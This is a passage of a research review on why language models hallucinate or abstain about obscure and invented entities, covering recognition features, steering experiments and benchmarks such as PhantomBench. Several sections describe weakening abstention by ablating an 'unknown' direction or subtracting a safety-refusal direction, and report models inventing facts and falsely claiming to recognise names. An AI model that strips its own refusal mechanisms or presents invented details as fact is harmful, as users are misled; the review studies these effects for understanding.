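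Models had to be much larger to answer reliably than to tell real names from invented ones. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were right. The count rose from 0 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger ones. When the small models failed, they mostly identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict marking also failed some answers because the length limit had cut them off. More lenient marking raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, but the smallest model was still unreliable on 36 athletes whose names it could tell from invented ones.

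But in these models, the same measures were about as good at separating famous people and places from real but obscure ones, such as lower-league athletes and small villages, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. If that also holds for models that abstain, a thinly documented name may often register as unfamiliar, and the model would then abstain by default.

### Recognition in a base model

A model learns to abstain during post-training, but the recognition signal can come from pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for this signal in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small models from Google. The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models to complete sentences about their attributes. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded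 the rest.

The discarded group probably includes thinly documented subjects, such as a village whose river the model knows but whose founding year it doesn't. The "known" label is also generous. Films had six attributes, including director, screenwriter and running time, and a film could count as known even if the model got four of the six wrong. A feature that separates known from unknown films therefore indicates that the model has learned something about a film, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knows the running time.

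For each feature, at the last token of the entity's name, the researchers calculated a separation score,

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it),

and a matching score for unknown entities with the terms reversed. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, to find a general signal and avoid one that worked only for, say, songs. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men".

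Famous names are also more predictable text, so the features might have been tracking predictability. The researchers checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of the token they were active on.

The features gave less clear-cut results for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This test also included Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The "unknown" feature was active for 53 per cent of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama. The "known" feature was active for 6, 22 and 13 per cent respectively. Some of those titles may have occurred in the training text anyway, but a feature that marks about a fifth of new songs as known, as in Gemma 2 9B, would allow many guesses.

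To see whether a chat model uses these features, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature produced abstentions almost every time, for all four types of entity. Boosting the "known" feature reduced abstentions slightly. The unmodified model abstained when asked about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer with the "known" feature boosted.

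In a further test they removed the "unknown" direction d from every weight matrix W that adds to the model's activations,

W_new = W − W dᵀd,

so that no layer could write along it. The modified model abstained much less. They had found the direction in the base model, before any training on when to abstain, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

The activity of Brzezinka's models separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but without a connection between this signal and the decision to answer, the models hardly ever abstained. How developers train a model to use the signal strongly affects how much it guesses.

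### What recognition does to recall

The recognition features also affect whether a model retrieves facts at all. Gemma recalls facts in much the same steps as the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained. Certain late attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. One such head in Gemma 2 2B promoted the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Westfalen" for the German town of Detmold.

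*Do I Know This Entity?* found that these heads paid more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the entity was famous, and boosting the "known" feature increased it. An unfamiliar name can therefore make a fact harder to retrieve, as well as make the model more likely to abstain. If the training data covers the village just enough for the model to store its founding year, but too little for its name to register as familiar, the model could fail to retrieve the year when answering.

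In the opposite error, the attention heads attend to a name about which the model knows few facts. If the resulting answer draws on what the model does know about the entity, it is an associated hallucination; otherwise, it is an unassociated one.

The link between recognition and what a model reports about itself is weaker. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the recognition features moved the answer in the expected direction, though the "known" feature had only a slight effect. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports similar errors in newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of the invented names used as controls. The models' internal signals could be more accurate than these written claims,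 but the claims make it unsafe to assume that current chatbots reliably treat an invented name as unfamiliar.

A signal for the requested attribute would have to depend on the whole question. *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, by reading its activations at the end of the instruction, just before the answer. The researchers excluded questions the model declined to answer and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

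This uncertainty feature is a better candidate for a warning about the village's founding year than any feature that responds only to the village's name. But with an AUROC of 0.73, it ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. The errors involved both known and unknown entities, so part of its success may come from detecting whether the entity is known.

### How much the interventions prove

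The boosts in these experiments were large. Lindsey and colleagues had to raise features well beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. In Gemma, the added vector was about twice as long as the activations it was added to. Boosts this large show that a direction can control abstention, but are weaker evidence that it usually does so at natural levels. Removing the "unknown" direction from Gemma's weights is more convincing evidence of that, because it adds nothing artificial.

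The two studies also differ on which side of the mechanism is stronger. In Haiku, boosting the familiarity features made the model guess about Batkin and Batson, but boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it abstain on Jordan. In Gemma 2 2B, boosting the "unknown" feature made the model abstain on nearly all unknown entities and could make it abstain on a well-known basketball player, while the "known" feature had only a small effect. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, features and prompts all differ, but neither model fits the idea of a single switch that works equally well in both directions.

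The results replicated only partly in other models. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects on abstention were smaller. Its top "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than a random feature did in only 1 of 10 comparisons, though the next-best feature did so in 9. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting the "unknown" feature made the model abstain more, and removing that feature's direction made it abstain less, but boosting the "known" feature did not reduce abstention.

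The step from partial familiarity to a confident error matters most here but has the least evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced it in a natural hallucination only once, on the Karpathy prompt. Most of the other hallucinations in these experiments occurred because the researchers had boosted a feature. Those cases show that false familiarity is enough to cause a guess, but not how often it causes guesses when nobody intervenes.

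The unmodified Gemma 2 2B chat model also guessed. When the researchers asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, it answered Berlin, although he was in the group it knew nothing about. Moderate boosts to the "unknown" feature made it abstain instead, and the largest produced partly garbled text. The recognition signal may have been wrong about his name, or correct but too weak to stop the answer. These explanations would call for different remedies, but the outputs alone cannot show which is right.

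### Is there one direction for abstaining?

Chat models also refuse harmful requests, often in similar words, and earlier research traced these refusals to a single direction in the activations. Two studies from 2026 compare them with declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, a request that a model should decline on safety, privacy or policy grounds, and an answerable counterpart to each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the declined prompts and their counterparts, which gave one direction for missing knowledge and one for safety. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions of those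 models with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, so the overlap is large. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This is not additional evidence of overlap, because for two vectors of length one, the figure can be calculated from their cosine similarity.

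A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on missing knowledge reached only 58 to 63 per cent on harmful requests, where chance was 50. The signals specific to harmful requests and to unanswerable questions diverged sharply only in the last layers. The direction shared by both types promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two signals separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available.

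Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The pattern fits that account, but the shared part could also be preparation for an apology, since all six models had refused every declined prompt in the set. The pattern does not show how the model decided to decline.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions as another reason to abstain, and tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. For missing knowledge, they took real questions and swapped the entity for an invented one of the same type, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became a question about a novel called Starlight Reverie. With 64 such pairs for each reason p, they computed an abstention direction at each layer,

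r_p = (mean activation when the model should abstain) − (mean activation when it should answer),

scaled it to length one, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered new questions.

In Qwen3-4B, adding the missing-knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, both on answerable questions and on questions about invented entities. Subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. Directions from matched pairs worked better than directions from two unrelated sets of questions, which probably mix abstention with differences in topic and style. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

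Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.19 between the missing-knowledge and safety directions. This is well above the similarity of two random directions in Qwen's activations, typically within 0.02 of zero, but far below the figures from Son and colleagues. Differences in method may explain much of the gap. Son and colleagues matched their unanswerable and harmful prompts in topic and wording and reported the layer with the closest agreement, whereas Itai and colleagues compared trivia questions with harmful instructions and took the two directions from different layers. Both studies find some overlap, but these differences leave it unclear how far abstaining and refusing share a mechanism.

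Neither study provides much evidence about the real village with a little coverage. Itai and colleagues used only invented entities to represent missing knowledge, and Son and colleagues used fictional or unsupported ones. The resulting directions describe how a model abstains on an invented entity such as Quellmarsh. A model's activations might not move along them at all when the entity is real and only the attribute is missing.

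The overlap can still cause hallucinations. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the real film *When We First Met*. Without intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that it recalled no such character, and its answer expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted the safety direction, the model answered that Emily Lacey played the part. No such actress exists. The safety direction was computed from requests such as how to pick a lock, so it is unlikely to have supplied her name. Subtracting it seems only to have weakened the model's tendency to abstain, which allowed it to give an invented answer.

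## Where the invented details come from

Qwen3-4B answered Itai and colleagues' question with the name Emily Lacey. Once a model has started to answer, it uses the same process for correct and invented details, and can draw on what its weights hold about the entity or on the usual answers to that kind of question.

### Recall in three steps

Large models recall facts in much the same three steps as the small ones that Zucchet and colleagues trained. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", drawing on earlier work by Geva and colleagues.

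The feed-forward networks in the early layers add information to the activations at the tokens of Obama's name, until those activations carry many attributes that the training text connects with him, including Honolulu and perhaps Chicago. In the middle layers, attention moves some of this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The late layers read out an attribute by turning the activations at that token into probabilities.

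Each layer updates a token's activations h by addition,

h_new = h + a + m,

where a comes from attention and m from the feed-forward network. Only attention can bring in information from other tokens, so anything specific to Obama must reach the last token that way. The part that comes directly from his name is

a_name = Σ A_k (h_k W_V) W_O,

summed over the tokens k of the name and over the layer's attention heads. A_k is the attention that a head pays to token k, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies. By setting A_k to zero, researchers can cut this route and see whether the answer depended on it.

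If the model has stored Obama's birthplace well, it answers Honolulu. But the training text also mentions Obama and Chicago together very often, so the same three steps can produce Chicago instead. If a name carries too little information, the model may fill the gap with any city.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang and colleagues separated these two failures using 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out attributes with several acceptable answers, such as a location that could be a city or a country, and attributes that a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship. They then had the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete every sentence with the most probable words.

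For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name to the last token and compared the model's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q),

which is zero if the block changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if the block changed the probabilities by more than a set threshold, and as an unassociated one otherwise.

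Llama answered 3,506 prompts correctly and produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The figures for Mistral were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. In both models, about 85 per cent of the errors were unassociated, meaning they drew little on the person in the question.

The same wrong answer can belong to either type, so a reader can't identify the type from the answer alone. Suppose a model dates the thinly documented village to 1768. If the walking guide gives that year for the building of the village bridge, and the model has stored the date with the village's name, the error is associated. If the model has stored no date for the village and produces 1768 only because it is a likely year in a sentence about a village, the error is unassociated.

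Associated errors closely resembled correct answers inside the models. Activations at the person's name were about as large for both, with a ratio of 0.99 in Llama. For unassociated errors, the ratio to correct answers was 0.96 at the first layer and fell further in the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues traced this difference to the feed-forward weights, which respond more strongly to inputs that line up with their main directions. The inputs for names in correct answers and associated errors lined up well with these directions, which suggests that the model had learned more about those people during pretraining.

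At the last token, activations started out similar for all prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of Llama, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each person's name had brought in different information. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, whose activations continued to reflect the wording that the prompts shared, such as "the name of the father of". The model also concentrated its output probability on a few candidates for correct answers and associated errors, but spread it over many possible names for unassociated errors.

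Some of this pattern follows from how the errors are defined. If researchers classify errors as associated because they depend on attention to the name, those errors will show strong attention to the name. But the definition doesn't require their activations to resemble those of correct answers. A model could use what it had stored about Obama, wrongly answer that he was born in Chicago, and still have different activations from those that lead to Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues found almost no such difference for associated errors. On a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means well-separated ones, associated errors in Llama scored 0.002 against correct answers, while unassociated errors scored 0.40.

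### Detecting the errors and training a model to abstain

The overlap makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simple signals, the probability of the answer and the number of Wikipedia page views for the person. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

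| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probability of the answer did not help separate associated errors from correct answers. Sampling five answers to each prompt and measuring how well they agreed helped only a little, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago will tend to answer Chicago repeatedly.

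However, the paper's 2025 title overstates the result. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is too low to rely on but clearly better than chance, so the activations contain some information about whether an associated answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) published the work as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, with the more moderate claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness.

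The researchers next tried to teach Llama to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, each now paired with a statement that it did not know the answer, and on 1,000 prompts with their original correct answers. The tuned model abstained on 82 per cent of new prompts that had produced unassociated errors, but on only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated errors. That was no higher than the 29.5 per cent rate for prompts it had previously answered correctly.

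Training a model on associated errors instead barely helped. It abstained on 33 per cent of new associated cases and 23.5 per cent of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of associated errors. Each one mostly reflects the particular person it is about, whereas unassociated errors share a pattern that a model can learn to connect with "I don't know".

### Is the danger greatest in the middle?

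The common account of hallucination described earlier suggests that risk peaks at middling coverage, where a name is familiar but the details are missing. Cheang and colleagues sorted people into three groups by average monthly Wikipedia page views, and their data complicate this account. The table gives Llama's results for the most-viewed group, the least-viewed group and the whole dataset. The last column is calculated from the others.

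| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| All prompts | 29% | 11% | 60% | 16% |

Associated errors were far more common for popular people, but unassociated errors still made up 71 per cent of errors in the most popular group. For the least popular people, partial knowledge hardly contributed to wrong answers. A wrong founding year for a thinly documented village is therefore more likely to be a typical founding year for villages than a misused fact about that village.

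The data from Cheang and colleagues do not establish that associated errors peak in the middle popularity group. The paper shows that group only in a chart, and its text gives neither the page-view cut-offs nor the group sizes. If the three groups were equally large, the totals would imply that the middle group had about 29 per cent correct answers, 19 per cent associated errors and 52 per cent unassociated errors, and associated errors would peak there. But that does not fit well with the paper's description, which says associated errors become more common as popularity rises. For the middle group's rate to be no higher than the highest group's, the lowest group would have to contain less than a fifth of the prompts. Errors of both types together were most common in the lowest group.

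But a base model rarely abstains, and a chat model may. Suppose that the Llama model tuned on unassociated errors abstained at the same rates whatever the number of page views. It would still give 18 per cent of its unassociated errors and 72 per cent of its associated ones. As a share of all questions, the remaining errors would be

- lowest group: 0.18 × 94 + 0.72 × 1 = 17.6 per cent
- highest group: 0.18 × 34 + 0.72 × 14 = 16.2 per cent
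- all prompts: 0.18 × 60 + 0.72 × 11.4 = 19.0 per cent.

Both extreme groups are below the overall average, so the middle group would have to be above it, whatever the groups' sizes. Abstention would remove most of the errors about obscure people, creating a peak in the middle that the base model did not have.

This peak is small and depends on a figure from only 200 test prompts. If the tuned model abstained on 78 per cent of unassociated cases instead of 82, the lowest group would have as many errors as the average, and the peak could disappear. The change in the type of error is more robust. In the highest group, associated errors would rise from 29 per cent of all errors before tuning to about 62 per cent after it. When a model learns to abstain on unfamiliar names, a larger share of its remaining errors are therefore the kind that its own signals detect worst.

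### Why some questions draw more guesses

In unassociated errors, the details must come from something other than the entity. The kind of attribute a question asks for affects how easily a model can supply one. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well a single simple formula could describe different relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country.

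Let s be a model's activations for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and o its activations for the corresponding answer, France. An affine map multiplies s by a matrix and adds a constant,

ô = W s + b,

using the same W and b for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted a map for each relation on 75 per cent of its known pairs. They then measured on the remaining pairs how much closer the map brought the subject to the right answer,

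Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)],

where cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that one map works well for the whole relation, which they call relational linearity. If a landmark's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of its country, and the map raised this to 0.95, the score for that pair would be 0.90.

The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a person and their father scored 0.69. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can use the regular structure of the country relation to produce a country for any landmark, even one it has never encountered. The map may send an invented landmark to the region of the model's internal space that represents countries, and the model then names one. No single map works as well for fathers, so the model has less to base an answer on and may be more likely to abstain.

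To test this, they built SyntHal, a set of questions about invented entities. It covers 15 relations, with 200 questions for each. A program assembled the names of people, companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes from lists of plausible parts, which gave subjects such as Tedoso Hall and Dalete Systems. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000 questions. The researchers put the questions to chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and told them to answer with a single short phrase. Any specific answer, even a hedged one, counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was

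hallucinations / (hallucinations + abstentions).

Models guessed more often on the more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between Δcos, which measures linearity, and the hallucination rate was 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. In one guess, a model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States. Models sometimes guessed on relations with low scores too. When asked who headed Dalete Systems, a relation that scored 0.62, one model invented the name Golan Vekstein.

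The instruction affected the hallucination rate even more than the relation did. When the models were asked for a short phrase, the average rate ranged from 21 per cent for Llama to 87 per cent for Qwen. Without that instruction, it fell to 0.1 per cent for Llama and 27 per cent for Qwen. When the researchers told the models to answer only if they knew, and otherwise to reply "I don't know", none of the four guessed on more than 4 per cent of the questions. Linearity may help explain which questions a model guesses on, but the short-phrase instruction caused most of the guesses in this experiment.

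The correlation also has a simpler possible explanation. Fewer than 200 countries are commonly used as answers, and a few of them account for a large share of famous landmarks, whereas almost every person has a different father. A model that has no information about Tedoso Hall can therefore guess a common country, but no father is a comparably common answer. Having few possible answers might make a relation both easier to fit with an affine map and easier to guess on, without the map causing any guesses.

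Lu and colleagues checked this by calculating the effective number of answers for each relation, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the known answers. If 200 answers are equally common, exp(H) is 200; if a few dominate, it is much lower. Once they controlled for the logarithm of this number, Δcos no longer significantly predicted the hallucination rate (p = 0.09). It remained significant with the other five controls they tried for the range of answers. With 15 relations, the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't alter the linear structure inside a model to see whether guessing changed, and they say their evidence does not establish a cause.

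SyntHal has no questions about dates, so it doesn't directly measure how models answer questions about founding years, and it tests only invented names. For real entities, Lu and colleagues used an existing collection of facts and examined 13,960 answers that differed from the recorded ones. About 81 per cent were plausible answers of the right type, and the share was higher for more linear relations. For example, when asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a fitting for camera flashes, a model answered Nike, a company that the word "shoe" probably suggested. Accuracy was also higher for more linear relations, so the same regular structure that may encourage guessing could also help models recall facts correctly.

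A common default answer can also make an unassociated error look consistent. *DECK* (2026) sorts hallucinations by consistency and confidence, and includes questions about rare entities from PopQA. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 30 per cent of these rare-entity samples were confident errors that stayed the same when the model answered again. *DECK* attributes them to PopQA's fixed question templates. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may repeatedly give the most common answer for that template, such as "politician". Cheang and colleagues would have seen fewer such errors because they asked about relatives and dates, which have no equally dominant answer. Repeating a question is therefore a weaker check when one answer is much more common than the rest.

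### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model can also give a wrong answer when its training text contained the right one. In knowledge overshadowing, two facts share some background but one is far more frequent, and the model gives the frequent answer to questions about either. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, give the example of a model that answers "Beijing" when asked for China's most important economic centre.

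For the real village, the frequent fact might be the founding date of a market town in the same district. If hundreds of pages say that the town was founded in 1698, and one says that the village was founded in 1742, the model may give 1698 for the village because both facts involve the same district and the word "founded". Something similar may have happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Karpathy with a famous paper in his field.

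Huang and colleagues measured the effect as a relative overshadowing rate,

RO = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question).

The denominator allows for a model that hasn't learned the common answer either. If a model gives the common answer to 90 per cent of rare questions and 95 per cent of common ones, RO is about 0.95.

To watch overshadowing develop, they trained Pythia models, a family of openly available research models, on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence in a group had the same four background tokens, a fifth token that varied, and a sixth that was the answer. The answer was the same for 5, 25 or 100 different fifth tokens, depending on the experiment, and different for one other fifth token. A model could therefore predict most answers from the background alone and needed the fifth token only for the exception.

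Early in training, the models learned the common answer and applied it to the exception as well, and RO rose to nearly 100 per cent. It later fell as they learned the exceptions. According to Huang and colleagues, errors on the numerous common cases dominate the total loss at first, so training mostly reduces those. Once the model predicts the common cases well, the exceptions account for more of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the errors on them.

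Greater imbalance made overshadowing start earlier but also end sooner, which seems surprising. The experiment's design may explain part of this. The researchers held the total number of tokens constant, so larger groups meant fewer groups and far fewer exceptions for the models to memorise. With sequences of six tokens, 2.6 million tokens leave room for about 72,000 exceptions at a ratio of 5 to 1, but only about 4,300 at 100 to 1.

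Larger models went through the phase faster, while larger datasets slowed recovery. The models recovered after many passes over the same data. A page of local history that appears once or twice in a huge pretraining corpus may never be repeated enough for a model to recover, although the experiment with random tokens did not test this.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a way to relate overshadowing to the other errors by comparing how strongly the model links a prompt's words to a wrong answer, Ψ(wrong), and to the right one, Ψ(right). If Ψ(wrong) is much greater than Ψ(right), the model gives the wrong answer with too much confidence. Overshadowing and the associated errors described by Cheang and colleagues fit this case. If both values are close to zero, as tends to happen with prompts unlike the training text, the answer depends on random word choice. Unassociated errors mostly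 resemble this second case, except where a default such as "politician" is so strong that the model gives it every time.

### How one invented detail leads to others

A chatbot seldom gives a bare year. It usually writes a sentence or a paragraph, and the probability of a whole answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on to a question q is

p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | q, y₁) × p(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

After the first token, the probability of each token depends on both the question and the tokens the model has already written, and the calculation doesn't mark any of those earlier tokens as guesses.

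The opening words of an answer can therefore determine whether the model abstains. Suppose it gives a probability of 40 per cent to an opening that leads to "I don't know" and 60 per cent to one that begins "The village was founded in". If it generates the second, the next token will almost certainly begin a year. A model that was close to abstaining can then give an invented date, such as 1768, with as little hedging as when it gives 1703 for Saint Petersburg.

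The year then affects the rest of the answer. In the same way, Haiku described pickleball because it had already given that as Michael Batkin's sport. Cheang and colleagues tested only completions with a single fact, and Lu and colleagues asked for short phrases, so their error rates don't include any further mistakes a longer answer would add.

A model that wrongly dates the founding of an English village to 1768 may add that this was during the reign of George III, who was king that year. The correct date, 1742, falls in the reign of George II. The model has combined a guess with a fact it has learned well, and the second detail is wrong only because the first one was. The added detail also makes the date look better supported, because a reader who looks up George III will find that he was king in 1768.

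## Do models abstain on invented subjects and guess on obscure ones?

According to the common account of hallucination, a model should guess a date for the real village, such as 1768, but abstain on the invented Quellmarsh. To test this, researchers need to ask the same models similar questions about invented and thinly documented entities, and count abstentions, right answers and wrong answers separately. When asked about athletes, Brzezinka's Polish models showed no such contrast because they hardly ever abstained. Three larger studies of other models each provide part of the comparison.

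### A test made of things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on 62,411 generated names of things that do not exist. Of these, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical and scientific, and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections, accidents and battles.

To make an invented term, a program replaced half the words in a real one with words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make an invented entity, the program joined a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word or phrase, such as "Wagner".

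The researchers then searched for each of the names in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, books and code. They discarded any name that appeared even once, in any of four styles of capitalisation. A few of the remaining names may belong to something real, because no corpus is complete and this one ends in 2023.

Some of the invented names are also odd, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Two people rated a sample of names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. Invented names scored significantly lower than rare real ones on specificity (2.64 against 3.62). They also scored lower on plausibility (3.71 against 4.29), but that difference was not significant. The comparison included only 12 real entities, so it could easily have missed a true difference in plausibility.

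PhantomBench's hallucination rate is

(responses that do not abstain) / (all responses).

The measure needs no answer key, because any information about a thing that does not exist is false. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a response as an abstention if the response expressed uncertainty, disputed the premise, asked for context or suggested a similar real name. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

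This definition of abstention is broad enough to include responses that contain inventions. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. When they asked Mistral 7B about the "Delta Air train crash", it replied that this was not a widely known incident, but then gave a place and an exact date for a different collision.

### Questions that assume their subject exists

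The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on every name had an average hallucination rate of 16.2 per cent when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4 per cent when asked what it was or meant. Averaging the results for each model gives 22.0 per cent for questions about a date and 28.7 per cent for questions about a place. These averages weight 17 categories equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as 28,347 terms from one medical dataset.

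Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted without saying. "When was Quellmarsh founded?" presupposes that Quellmarsh exists. Answering with any year accepts that presupposition, and so does answering "nobody knows". Rejecting it requires objecting to the premise instead of answering the question. "Does Quellmarsh exist?" makes no such presupposition, so "no" is an ordinary answer. The training text probably adds to the effect, because people seldom ask for the founding date of something that never existed.

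GPT-OSS 20B, an openly available OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows the effect most clearly. At its lowest reasoning setting, it affirmed the existence of only 5 per cent of the invented entities in a sample of 1,200. But when the researchers asked where these events had happened or where these things were, it gave an answer for 80 per cent of them. It therefore gave locations for about three-quarters of the entities even though it had not affirmed that they existed. Its behaviour depended on whether the researchers asked directly about an entity's existence.

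Presupposition does not explain all the differences between prompts. A question about a date presupposes existence just as firmly as a question about meaning, yet the date questions drew fewer false answers. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place has to be specific, while an explanation of a meaning can take many forms. Questions about a term's origin, its uses and its relation to other terms also drew more false answers than dates and places did. The name itself may help too, because a model can assemble a meaning for "pericline circuit" from its two words but can't get a date from them. (If a model presented such a meaning openly as a guess, the judge was supposed to count it as an abstention.)

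The pattern was partly reversed in one of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B. It wrongly affirmed existence for 10.0 per cent of names but gave a date for only 1.4 per cent and a place for 4.0 per cent. Affirming that something exists takes one word, whereas giving a date requires a particular fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model from Google, showed a gap for terms, with rates of 3 per cent on existence and 35 per cent on meaning, but none for entities, where both rates were 29 per cent. Asking first whether something exists will therefore catch many false premises with some models and few with others.

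This test also favors the existence question. Every name is invented, so a model that always denied that the subject exists would score perfectly on that question.

### Differences between models

Averaged over the four kinds of question, the hallucination rate was 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 33.9 per cent for Mistral 7B and 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The older Gemma 2 9B had a rate of about 16 per cent, so a model's family does not predict its behaviour well.

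Gemma 3 12B answered nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that do not exist, so the claimed contrast can only be small for this model. Even if it answered every question about obscure real subjects, the difference would be at most 27 percentage points.

Larger models were not consistently better. Among five Qwen 3 models, the rate for questions about an invented entity's location fell from 33 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 16 per cent at 14 billion, then rose to 43 per cent at 32 billion. For Llama, it rose from 4 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 36 per cent at 70 billion. Larger models have learned more names and facts, which may make a new name look familiar more often, but Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation.

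Their results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS 20B and a DeepSeek reasoning model mostly had higher rates than the ordinary models, except on existence questions. Jung and Gonen note that this agrees with AbstentionBench, a wider test of unanswerable questions. But they did not compare the same models with and without reasoning training, and the ordinary model Gemma 3 12B did worse than both reasoning models on most questions.

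They also report that GPT-OSS hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. For questions about where a term came from, the rate was 73 per cent at the low setting and 44 per cent at the medium. However, the medium rate covers only the quarter of these questions for which the model reached a final answer before it ran out of space. If it had finished them all, the rate could have been anywhere from 11 to 86 per cent.

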